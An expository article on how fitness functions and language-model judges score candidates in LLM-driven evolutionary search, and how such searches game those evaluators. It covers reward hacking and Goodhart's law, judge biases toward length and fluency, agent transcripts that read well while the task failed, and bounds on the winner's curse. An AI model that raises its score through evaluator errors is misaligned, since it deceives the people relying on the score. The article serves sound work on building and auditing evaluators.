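# Fitness functions for language-model search on open-ended tasks, and how they are gamed

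## Search by language models and the tasks that have no exact score

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate solutions, scores each one, drops the weak candidates, makes altered copies of the strong ones and scores those in turn. The rule that assigns the scores is the *fitness function*. Whatever computes it is the *evaluator*, which may be a program, a person, a language model or some mixture. For decades programmers wrote the altering step by hand, for instance as a rule that swaps fragments of two programs. In the early 2020s researchers began to use large language models for this step. The model reads a few good candidates and writes a new one.

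Search by language models works well where a program can check the answer. A story, a medical answer or a product concept has no exact check, so its score has to come from written criteria, other language models or people, and these can all be wrong. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates will therefore keep some because they are good and others because the evaluator overrated them.

### The search loop

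FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, shows the loop in a simple form. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to problems that are "easy to evaluate" though "hard to solve", including the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many points as possible from an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, so that no three lie on a line. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions, but a computer can easily check whether a given set breaks the rule.

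The user first writes an evaluator and a skeleton program. The evaluator takes a set of points and returns its size if the set obeys the rule, and nothing otherwise. The skeleton builds a set greedily. It ranks all the points of the grid with a priority function, then goes down the ranking and adds each point that does not complete a line. The priority function initially gives every point the value zero. FunSearch rewrites only this function.

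In each round, the system draws two earlier priority functions from its database, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them into a prompt in order of score, as version 0 and version 1. The prompt ends with an empty heading for version 2, and the language model writes the missing code. The system runs the new function inside the skeleton, scores the resulting set and stores the function, unless it crashed, ran too long or produced an invalid set. FunSearch keeps several separate populations, called islands, so that one early success doesn't fill the database with near-copies of itself. From time to time, it wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a top program of a surviving island.

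The language model does not change during the search. It may write nonsense, but this only wastes some computing time because the evaluator filters it out. FunSearch used about a million samples to find a program that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any that mathematicians had found before.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) scaled up the loop. Its system edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of ten or twenty lines. It can spend hours scoring one candidate, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting on a 1969 method that needs 49. The evaluator rounded every entry of a proposed solution to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so an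 almost correct solution could not pass.

Google also used AlphaEvolve where the score was only an approximation. It searched for a rule that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, and the evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. The engineers tested the winning rule on recent workloads that were not used in the search. After deployment, they measured its effect across Google's machines, where it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. A measure that is kept out of the search and used only to audit its results is an *independent check*.

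Open-source versions soon followed. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports results that match or surpass AlphaEvolve's on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Now that the loop is freely available, where it can be used depends on the evaluator. Google DeepMind (2025) presented AlphaEvolve as a tool for fields where people can measure progress clearly, and Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automated evaluator as its main limitation. Even in such fields, the evaluator takes work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

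### Tasks that resist specification

A task resists specification when nobody can write a rule in advance that ranks the candidates as the user would. The cap set problem is near the opposite extreme, because the size of a valid set is exactly what the mathematician wants to maximize. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes human objectives such as truthfulness and helpfulness as bundles of many criteria that shift with context, and argues that a single score has to compress them. Different candidates then end up with the same score. For example, a weak evaluator may give equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

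Fiction shows why it is hard to score work on several criteria at once. Cutting explanation from a ghost story adds suspense but reduces clarity. A rule that adds up points for both must fix their relative weights, and weights that suit a ghost story will be wrong for a picture book for small children. The reader matters too, because what counts as interesting depends on the observer, as Hughes, Dennis and colleagues argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024).

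The same medical advice can be right for one patient and wrong for another. Taking ibuprofen for a sprained ankle is ordinary for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with advanced kidney disease, so a scoring rule must account for facts that the question may have left out. Qualified people may also disagree about what is good. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveys about 250 papers on searches in which people supply the scores. The survey's Japanese version (Takagi, 2002) discusses filters that sharpen heart scans and other medical images. Only physicians can judge whether such a filter helps them find disease, and the best image may differ between doctors.

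In product design, the results also come late. A team comparing sketches of a new kitchen appliance learns only after the launch whether people buy it, and later still whether they keep using it. That is too late for a search loop that runs through thousands of candidates, so the loop has to score an early sign of success, such as how appealing the concept sounds.

A program can check some part of each of these tasks. For example, it can count the words of a story or compare a dose with a table. Even when the search is for programs, some qualities cannot be measured exactly. AlphaEvolve lets its users add grades from a language model for properties such as a program's simplicity, which Novikov and colleagues consider difficult to capture in an evaluation function.

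### People as the fitness function

Long before language models, researchers handled this problem by having a human user take the place of the fitness function, a method called *interactive evolutionary computation*. Takagi traces it to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 bred insect-like drawings on a computer by picking forms by eye for the program to mutate. SBART, a later program for abstract pictures, shows 20 images per generation. The user marks the best, and the program uses the formulas behind them to generate the next 20. Engineers used the same method to tune hearing aids, where only the wearer knows how the result sounds.

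The attraction is that users can judge candidates without explaining their judgements, but they tire, which limits how many they can judge. Takagi puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations, and a generation can hold no more pictures than fit on a screen, or no more melodies than a listener can remember. A user who looks at 20 pictures in each of 20 generations judges 400 candidates, compared with FunSearch's million. Human judgement also fluctuates over a session, but Takagi reports simulations in which realistic fluctuations had little influence on the search, so the number of judgements was the tighter constraint.

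One way to reduce user fatigue was to have a machine predict the user's score. *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues, 2006) tried this for the design of a microscopic vibrating part, with a set of four simple rules and with four machine-learning classifiers. These predictors were forerunners of the *judge*, a language model prompted to score or compare candidates. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a judge to guide a search and presents the method as automated interactive evolution, with "describable qualities" in place of "computable metrics".

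A language-model judge removes the limit that human fatigue put on the number of candidates. That limit also gave some accidental protection, because a person who stops after 400 pictures gives the search few chances to find one that the person likes for the wrong reasons. Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that a judge-driven search could end with solutions that fit the judge's biases but are no better.

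### How the score and the wanted quality come apart

The *target quality*, q, is the quality that the user wants from a candidate. The *evaluator error*, e, is the difference between the candidate's score and its target quality, so that

score = q + e.

An error that is the same for every candidate does not harm a search because, as Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Only errors that differ between candidates can do harm, because they let a candidate win through a large e instead of a large q. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the search pushes on the score, for example how many candidates it tries. *Evaluator gaming* means raising the score through the evaluator's errors instead of through better work. Researchers usually call it reward hacking, and neither term implies an intention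 to cheat.

A search can game its fitness function without any intention to do so. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes an evolutionary search that was supposed to produce an electronic oscillator. The winning circuit picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers instead of generating its own.

Goodhart's law, which Skalse and colleagues trace to Charles Goodhart in 1975, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to Wang and colleagues, higher scores for a language model's outputs at first go with better work, but strong optimisation leads to outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from, and superficial features then dominate the score.

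Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal leads to poor results on the true goal. They call a stand-in *hackable* if it ranks one way of behaving above another and the true goal ranks the two in the opposite order. If no such pair exists, a gain on the stand-in can never mean a loss on the true goal.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but safe, because no plan can beat another on that score while cleaning fewer rooms. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner would prefer. Equal weights can fail in the same way when the rooms differ in value. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom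 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a score of one point per room never reverses the owner's preferences. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the score ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. Any checklist that gives each item one point runs this risk when one item matters more than two others combined.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, when every possible behaviour is allowed, including random mixtures, two scoring rules (such as a stand-in and the true goal) are safe with respect to each other in this strict sense only if one of them rates everything the same. For a finite list of behaviours, there is always at least one less trivial safe pair. The result concerns whether harm is possible at all and gives little information about how likely it is under a limited search. Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes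 a more practical test, under which hacking has occurred when the optimised system does worse on the true goal than the system from which the optimisation started.

That yardstick misses cases in which the score rises but quality stays the same. Wahi reports one from a working system, where a prompt change raised the rate at which a judge approved the stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Such cases are also evaluator gaming. The narrower term *over-optimisation* refers to the stage at which the score still rises while target quality falls.

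### Three places where a score can act

Wahi sorts the methods by what the score changes. The lightest intervention is *best-of-K selection*, in which the model writes K answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change, so the winner is always an answer it could have written without selection. Rare answers that exploit a flaw in the evaluator can still appear if K is large enough. An answer that the model writes once in a thousand tries has a 1% chance of appearing among 10 answers and a 63% chance among 1,000.

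A score can also decide which revision of a text is kept. The text may be a program, as in AlphaEvolve, or a prompt, the instructions that a model reads before it answers. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Algorithm Design* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes methods in which language models rewrite prompts over many rounds to make them more effective. Mistakes last longer here than in best-of-K selection, because a bad instruction that scores well affects every answer the prompt produces. Anyone can read the change and undo it, but reading it may not be enough to predict its effects. Wahi notes that a one-line instruction can alter behaviour a great deal, while a long addition can hardly alter it at all.

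Training uses the score to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Behaviour that the original model almost never showed can become routine, and the changed weights are hard to interpret.

An evaluator that overrates length does damage in every one of these settings. Selection keeps the wordy answers, prompt revision adds an instruction to elaborate, and training makes the model wordier. Evidence about an evaluator's flaws in one setting is therefore relevant to the others, but the size of the damage in one cannot be used to estimate it in another. Training can move furthest from the starting model, but Wahi shows with a counterexample that distance alone does not determine how exposed a method is. A large change may lead to answers that the evaluator scores accurately, while a small one may favor answers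 close to the starting model's that the evaluator overrates.

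## How evaluators are built for open-ended tasks

A search needs to score or at least rank its candidates, but a language model produces text. Methods for turning that text into a score differ in how much they rely on the judge and how much they rely on a fixed formula, and a search can game each method differently.

### The probability of "yes"

The simplest question for a judge has only two answers, for example whether a patient leaflet mentions the main side effect. A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the evaluator can read these probabilities at the point where the answer begins. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula:

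p(yes) = Y / (Y + N)

Y is the total probability of all tokens that mean yes, such as "yes" and "YES", and N is the total for no. If the judge gives 0.60 to yes, 0.20 to no and the rest to other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

A plain verdict discards most of this information. If 30 of 50 leaflets pass, the verdicts alone can't rank those 30, but the probabilities can. Each candidate's score is also independent of the rest of the pool. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) notes this advantage for a labelling system at LinkedIn, but adds that dividing by Y + N does not calibrate the score. A score of 0.75 doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is right three times out of four.

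*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared a judge's token probabilities with actual results on 490 pairs of answers, where the judge had to pick the better one. The probabilities differed from the observed win rates by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.12 when the judge wrote down a probability instead. A search could still work if all the scores were too high, because it only needs the right order, but the token probabilities also got the order wrong. The first answer won 57% of the time in pairs where its token probability averaged 0.31, but only 36% of the time where it averaged 0.69.

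The choice of answer words also matters, because a model may lean towards the token "A" over "B" whatever the letters stand for. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) therefore assigns the meanings at random and measures the bias by swapping them. The probability is still a convenient score that takes little compute when the question is narrow and has a clear answer, but for a question like "Is this a good story?" it reduces everything the user cares about to one word.

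### Scores on several dimensions

For broader qualities, the judge can give a mark on a scale, say from 1 to 5. The traditional method takes the mark that the judge considers likeliest. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the probabilities of all the marks and computes the expected value:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Suppose a judge gives each of two stories a 4 with probability 0.6. The remaining 0.4 probability is on a 5 for the first story and a 2 for the second. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.2.

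A single score for overall quality doesn't show the reasons behind it, so many evaluators use several scores. In *StorySpark*, a search for story premises, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) have a judge score each premise for fascination, completeness and originality. The evaluator can then average the three scores, or keep them separate and rank candidates by *Pareto dominance*. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Candidates that no other candidate dominates get rank 1. The evaluator then sets these aside and gives rank 2 to the undominated candidates among the rest, and so on.

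Four premises with invented scores show the difference:

| Premise | Fascination | Completeness | Originality | Average | Pareto rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 40 | 95 | 68.3 | 1 |
| Q | 75 | 90 | 45 | 70.0 | 1 |
| R | 72 | 70 | 70 | 70.7 | 1 |
| S | 65 | 68 | 60 | 64.3 | 2 |

If the search keeps the two premises with the highest average scores, it drops P, the most original one. Pareto ranking keeps P and drops only S, because R scores higher than S on every dimension. Yang and colleagues avoid averaging early because a later step can complete an original but unfinished premise.

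Pareto ranking can be gamed through a single dimension, because no candidate can dominate one that holds the highest score on any dimension. If the judge overrates P's originality by 30 points, this error alone may secure P's place, while in an average of three dimensions it would add only 10 points. The ranking also separates candidates less well as the number of dimensions grows. If scores were random and independent, one candidate would dominate the other in a quarter of pairs with three dimensions. With ten dimensions, this would happen in only one pair in 512, so almost every candidate would have rank 1.

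Choosing a final winner requires weighting the dimensions somehow. Yang and colleagues report the plain average of the scores for finished premises. It makes sense to keep the scores separate while candidates can still improve, and to average them once the user is prepared to defend the weights.

Neither method corrects the marks. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) finds that judges' ratings agree well with people's when they rank story-writing systems, but that the correlations are moderate to weak for individual stories. A search compares individual stories, so it depends on the less reliable ratings.

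### Weighted rubrics

A *rubric* splits the judgement into written criteria, usually with weights, and the judge checks them one by one. Positive weights mark wanted content and negative weights mark errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give a common formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*:

score = (weights of the wanted items present + weights of the errors avoided) / (sum of all weights)

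The score uses the absolute value of each weight, so it lies between 0 and 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) words each error as something the answer avoids, which gives the same arithmetic.

In the earlier example, a person with advanced kidney disease has a sprained ankle. Ibuprofen is dangerous for them, and paracetamol is the usual alternative. Answer A recommends paracetamol and explains when to have the ankle examined. Answer B does the same, adds advice on rest and cooling, and then suggests ibuprofen if the pain persists.

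| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol | +5 | yes | yes |
| Explains when to have the ankle examined | +3 | yes | yes |
| Describes rest and cooling | +2 | no | yes |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −5 | no | yes |
| **Score** | | 13/15 = 0.87 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| **Score without the ibuprofen criterion** | | 8/10 = 0.80 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

With the full rubric, A wins by 0.87 to 0.67. If the rubric's writer forgets about ibuprofen, B wins by 1.0 to 0.8, even though the judge checks every remaining criterion correctly. The error is entirely in the rubric, so a better judge would not remove it. A search using this rubric would keep B and generate variations on it.

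*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, instead subtracts the penalties from the points earned and divides by the maximum for wanted content. A then gets 8/10 = 0.8 and B gets (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5. An answer scores below zero if its penalties exceed the points it earned. For a single question, this formula ranks answers in the same order as the one above, since both scores rise with the net points. The choice matters when the search scores a prompt by its average over many questions. An empty answer to the ankle question earns 5/15 = 0.33 under the first formula, because it avoids recommending ibuprofen, and 0 under the second. Under the first formula, a prompt that makes the model decline to answer would earn similar credit on every question with a heavy penalty.

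Under both formulas, an answer's good points can offset a dangerous one. B scores 0.67, the same as a safe answer that only recommends paracetamol and more than a safe answer that only explains when to have the ankle examined (8/15 = 0.53). If the pool contains nothing better, the search keeps the dangerous answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that models trained on weighted sums learn to score points this way, meeting easy criteria while missing critical ones.

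A veto prevents a serious failure from being averaged away. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, a confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels all other credit, so B would get zero. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures separately from the weighted total. However, with a veto, one false alarm from the judge eliminates a good answer, and a nearly good answer can score the same as a hopeless one, so the search cannot favor it. These drawbacks are acceptable when the veto guards against a dangerous drug, but probably not when it guards against a clumsy sentence.

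Some evaluators replace each yes or no with the judge's probability of yes, which brings the problems of that score into the rubric. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights then have unequal influence. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 when an answer names a dose and 0.05 when it doesn't, but 0.6 when the tone is kind and 0.4 when it isn't. The judge separates good from bad on both criteria, but naming the dose raises the score by 0.9 and a kind tone raises it by only 0.2, so the search will favor naming doses over improving the tone.

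Rubrics work well for tasks where someone can specify in advance what a good answer contains and, especially, what would make an answer harmful. Physicians wrote such rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Rubrics work less well for fiction, because a story can meet every criterion and still be dull.

### Pairwise comparisons and tournaments

A judge can also read two candidates and name the better one, which avoids the question of what a 7 out of 10 means. To turn many such results into a ranking, evaluators often use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every candidate i a strength s, and the probability that i beats j is

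P(i beats j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)).

A candidate with three times the strength of its opponent should win 75% of their matches. The evaluator computes the strengths that make the observed match results most probable.

The Elo system, which comes from chess, does the same job with small updates after each match. If R stands for a rating, the expected result for A against B is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)),

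and after the match A's rating becomes

R(A) + K × (S(A) − E(A)).

S(A) is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the rating change. *ART* (2025), which describes a tournament for language-model answers, works through a match between ratings of 1600 and 1400. The stronger side has an expected result of 0.76. With K = 32 and 1-or-0 scoring, a win would add about 8 points to its rating and a loss would subtract about 24. *ART* instead bases S(A) on the margin of victory, so a win by 85 to 70 counts as 0.575. The stronger side's rating then drops to 1594 even though it won, because 0.575 is below the expected 0.76.

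Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, is built around such a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. A scientist states a research goal, and copies of Google's Gemini model with different prompts divide up the work. Some copies write hypotheses and others review them using web searches. Another runs the tournament, and another writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the top-ranked ones. A new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200 and has to win its own matches. It never replaces the hypothesis it came from, so a failed improvement doesn't remove the original. The system also summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the prompts for later rounds.

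A full tournament among 100 hypotheses would take 4,950 matches, so Co-Scientist mostly pairs hypotheses that resemble each other and gives priority to new and high-ranked ones. The judge compares low-ranked hypotheses in a single turn, but simulates a scientific debate of several turns before deciding between high-ranked ones. Gottweis and colleagues tested 2,000 matches in both orders and found that the older of two Gemini models, when given a simple comparison prompt, favoured whichever hypothesis came second. The debate prompt almost eliminated this bias and was more accurate at picking the better of two high-ranked ideas.

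To test whether higher ratings mean better hypotheses, Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of the questions. This is good evidence for questions that have a correct answer, but open research goals don't have one. On 203 such goals, later hypotheses in a run had higher ratings than early ones. These ratings come from the tournament itself, and Gottweis and colleagues note that they are not based on independent ground truth.

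In a small blind test with experts, Co-Scientist did best of four systems on 11 research goals, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from a random order. Gottweis and colleagues call for further studies. Laboratory tests gave more direct evidence. Oncologists chose five drugs from the 30 top-ranked proposals for treating a form of leukaemia, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. The top of the list therefore held useful ideas, but nobody tested drugs from the bottom, so the experiment does not show how much of the success was due to the ranking and how much to the oncologists' choices.

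Tournament ratings are relative, so the best hypothesis in a poor pool still gets a high rating. A single rating per candidate also cannot represent circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This can happen if, for instance, the judge looks at a different quality in each pair. Tournaments are a sensible choice when comparing candidates is much easier than grading them and the user wants a shortlist to examine, but they cannot establish that anything on the shortlist is good enough to use.

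### Biases of language-model judges

All these forms inherit the biases of the judge. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) summarise the known biases in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. Judges tend to prefer long, fluent and confident answers, can be influenced by the order in which they read the candidates, and favour their own text.

These biases harm some searches more than others. Position bias matters only when the judge sees several candidates at once, and running each match in both orders exposes it. A judge's preference for its own style mostly cancels out when one model wrote all the candidates, because each gets a similar bonus. It does more damage when candidates from different models or from people compete. Length bias is the most troublesome of the three, because any model can make an answer longer and each revision can add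 a little more.

Quinn and colleagues consider it an especially serious mistake for a judge to pass an AI agent's failed attempt because the record reads well. For example, an agent may describe its plan, report success and say a polite goodbye although the booking it was supposed to make has failed. To reduce such errors, they used a search to rewrite the judge's rubric, drawing on records whose true outcomes they knew, and kept the judge model the same. On customer-service tasks, the share of failed attempts that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. This is a difference of three cases, and overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly.

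### Program checks combined with judged criteria

An evaluator can use code to check the parts of a task that can be checked exactly, and a judge to assess the rest. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, divides an evaluator into three stages. The first checks whether a candidate program runs and is safe to run. A program that fails gets a score such as −10,000, and AlphaEvolve then ignores it. The second stage tests whether the program behaves correctly and respects its constraints, and the third measures how well it performs.

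In the second stage, Google Cloud recommends partial credit. A program that passes four of five tests should get 0.8, so that its score reflects how close it is to passing them all. The guide recommends the same approach even for hard constraints, with penalties that shrink as the candidate gets closer to meeting them. These graded penalties help guide the search, but they have the same drawback as the −5 for ibuprofen, since a candidate can offset a small enough penalty with gains elsewhere. For reward hacking, the guide suggests penalties of −10,000 or more, which no such gains can offset.

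The same structure works for text. For a product description, a program could first check the length and then compare the price and materials with the shop's database. A judge would score only the text's appeal. A description with invented materials could then no longer win, however much the judge liked it.

Adding the two kinds of score takes care because they may use their scales differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the example of a program that measures how closely an answer matches a reference text. An answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. The judge in the same evaluator gives 0, 0.5 or 1, so in a plain average a one-step difference in the judge's score outweighs all nine extra mistakes. The paper's method stretches the scores within each group of candidates before combining them. Essential criteria then need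 a safeguard, since otherwise the least bad of several failures could receive full marks.

The weights can also come from data. *AutoMetrics*, by Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), starts from a task description and fewer than 100 human ratings. A language model writes 17 candidate measures for the task, most of them single criteria or rubrics for a judge. The system then adds suitable measures from a collection of 48 published metrics and uses regression to find the weights that best predict the human ratings. For product descriptions, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.38 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary judge (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For travel plans, the correlation depended heavily on the judge model, at 0.37 with one model and −0.03 with another.

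Fitted weights are attractive when users can rate examples but cannot explain their ratings. But the weights are fitted only to the examples people rated, and a search soon produces candidates unlike those examples. If longer descriptions happened to be better among the first 100 rated examples, the regression will reward length, and the search will produce descriptions much longer than any that people rated.

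### MADE, a search guided by a judge alone

MADE (Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution), the system that Zhao and colleagues presented in November 2025, does without any program that measures quality. Three roles share the work, each filled by a language model. The *requirement decomposer* turns the user's instruction into a list of k requirements that a judge can check separately. For a chart, these might be that it is a scatter plot and that it has a title. The *creator* writes and revises candidates. The *judge* marks each requirement as met (1) or not met (0) and writes comments on what is missing. The fitness is the share of requirements met:

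fitness = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k

This is a rubric with equal weights and no negative criteria.

MADE keeps a population of four candidates. After each evaluation, the best candidates pass unchanged into the next generation, and the top two serve as parents. The creator fills the remaining places by repairing the parents based on the judge's comments. The loop runs for three rounds or until a candidate meets every requirement, so a full run produces at most about 13 candidates. The creator was GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and the judge was the stronger GPT-4o. On a chart-drawing benchmark, MADE scored 59.9 out of 100 when the creator received the judge's comments and 54.3 when it received only the numerical scores.

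Zhao and colleagues' headline result is that the share of requirements met on DevAI, a set of 55 software projects with 365 requirements in total, rose from 39.9% to 61.9%. The 39.9% is the score of a rival system, GPT-Pilot. MADE's own first generation already met 48.5%, so the search itself added 13.4 percentage points. Over the same three rounds, the number of projects with every requirement met fell from two to one (3.64% to 1.82%). A change of one project is too small to draw conclusions from, but it is odd because the search carries its best candidates forward and should have kept a complete one. Either the judge that guided the search and the final scorer scored that project differently, or the two figures come from separate runs.

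The comparison with GPT-Pilot also depends on the evaluator. The figures for MADE's rivals match those in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), the paper that introduced DevAI. In that paper, a judge with tools for searching the project files gave GPT-Pilot 39.89%, and a simpler judge without those tools gave the same programs 4.09%. Three human experts agreed on 28.96% after long discussion. Changing the evaluator moved the result far more than MADE's search did. The judge with tools scored GPT-Pilot higher than the experts did, so MADE's true lead could be larger than reported, but nobody has published a human score for MADE's programs.

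On InfoBench, which tests whether answers follow instructions with many constraints, the share of hard tasks with a perfect pass rose from 72% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues do not name the scorer for this benchmark or for DevAI. They state that the judge gave the final scores on the other two benchmarks, the chart-drawing test and BigGen, a test of reasoning and planning. The chart-drawing score rose from 46.2 for a single attempt to 59.9, and the BigGen score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. On both, the same judge had also selected candidates during the search, although it had a reference image to compare the charts against.

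These gains may be real, but another judge or a person might not see them, since a rise in target quality and a rise in evaluator error would look the same in such scores. Zhao and colleagues tested the judge's stability by adding noise to the chart images and making its answers more random, and its scores stayed highly consistent. But a judge that always overrates long answers is also consistent, and repeating the question will not reveal the error. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes one step towards an independent check by training with one judge and testing with a larger one not used in training. Both judges still belong to the Qwen3 family and apply the same kind of rubric, so they may share errors.

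Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to compute the score deterministically, so that the same candidate always gets the same score, rather than leave the calculation to the language model. MADE partly follows this advice. It adds up the verdicts with a formula, so anyone can trace a score back to the requirements behind it, but the verdicts come from a model, and the formula can't correct any that are wrong.

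The evidence does not entirely favour fixed formulas either. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with two kinds of rubric score. A program computed one as a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts, and the judge gave the other as a single mark from 1 to 10 after reading the whole rubric. The single mark gave better results overall. Gunjal and colleagues find fixed weights easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. A judge that grades the answer as a whole can ignore a missing item that doesn't matter. On the medical benchmark, however, GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training scores and the final grades, so part of the single mark's advantage may again come from using the same judge for both.

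Deterministic scoring is the right default for a long search wherever a program can measure what the user wants. Among thousands of candidates, some will exploit even a rare error in the evaluator, and a fixed calculation is much easier to inspect and repair. Using a judge as the only evaluator is reasonable for short searches like MADE's, where about a dozen candidates compete and a person reads the winner before anyone uses it. For most open-ended tasks, which fall between these cases, a program can enforce the hard limits and do the arithmetic, while the judge decides only the criteria that require reading. A judge's overall score is more defensible as a second opinion on the finalists, provided that judge did not guide the search.

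## What theory says about selecting on an imperfect score

A judge that works well for choosing among a dozen candidates may fail with a thousand, even if its errors stay the same. This is because the search selects candidates by their score, q + e, which does not separate target quality (q) from evaluator error (e). Probability theory shows how much of a winning score is likely to be error and when more search starts to do harm.

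### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose a judge scores K openings for a story and the highest-scoring one is kept. Openings that the judge overrates are more likely to win, so the winner's score is too high on average, even if the judge's errors average zero over all the openings the model might write. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies the term to best-of-K selection.

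Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a limit for the effect. If the errors average zero, the expected overstatement (the winner's score minus its quality) is at most

√(2v log K).

Here log is the natural logarithm, and v bounds the spread of the errors. For normally distributed errors, v is their variance. In general, v must be large enough that the average of exp(t × e) is at most exp(vt²/2) for every number t. This condition also limits how often very large errors occur.

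The proof starts from the fact that the winner's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors. For any positive t, exp(t × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all the candidates, and this sum has an expected value of at most K × exp(vt²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/t + vt/2. Choosing t = √(2 log K / v) minimizes this expression and gives the bound.

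The bound grows slowly with K. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises it by 41%. Reducing v also helps, for example by averaging several judges whose errors differ.

Overstatement alone does no damage, because an error shared by every candidate leaves the ranking unchanged, as does any rescaling that preserves the order. A large gap between score and quality therefore doesn't prove gaming, and an imperfect score need not lead to a decline in quality. The user loses the difference in quality between the best candidate in the pool and the one that won. Since the winner scored at least as high as the best candidate, this loss can't exceed the difference between their errors. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected loss by 2√(2v log K).

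Both bounds still hold when the search uses earlier scores to choose later candidates, but only if the new candidates' errors still average zero and obey the same v, whatever the earlier candidates and scores were. An evolutionary search can easily break this condition. If a story won because the judge overrates its style, its descendants will probably share both the style and the error.

### Two pools of candidates

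Suppose first that quality and error are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Their sum, the score, then has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best of 10 candidates has an expected score of 1.41 × 1.54 = 2.18. Quality and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of this, and the winner's expected quality is 1.09. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for independent normal variables with mean zero, which is that quality makes up, on average, a share Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)) of the score. If the error had a variance of 3, a quarter of the winning score would be quality on average.

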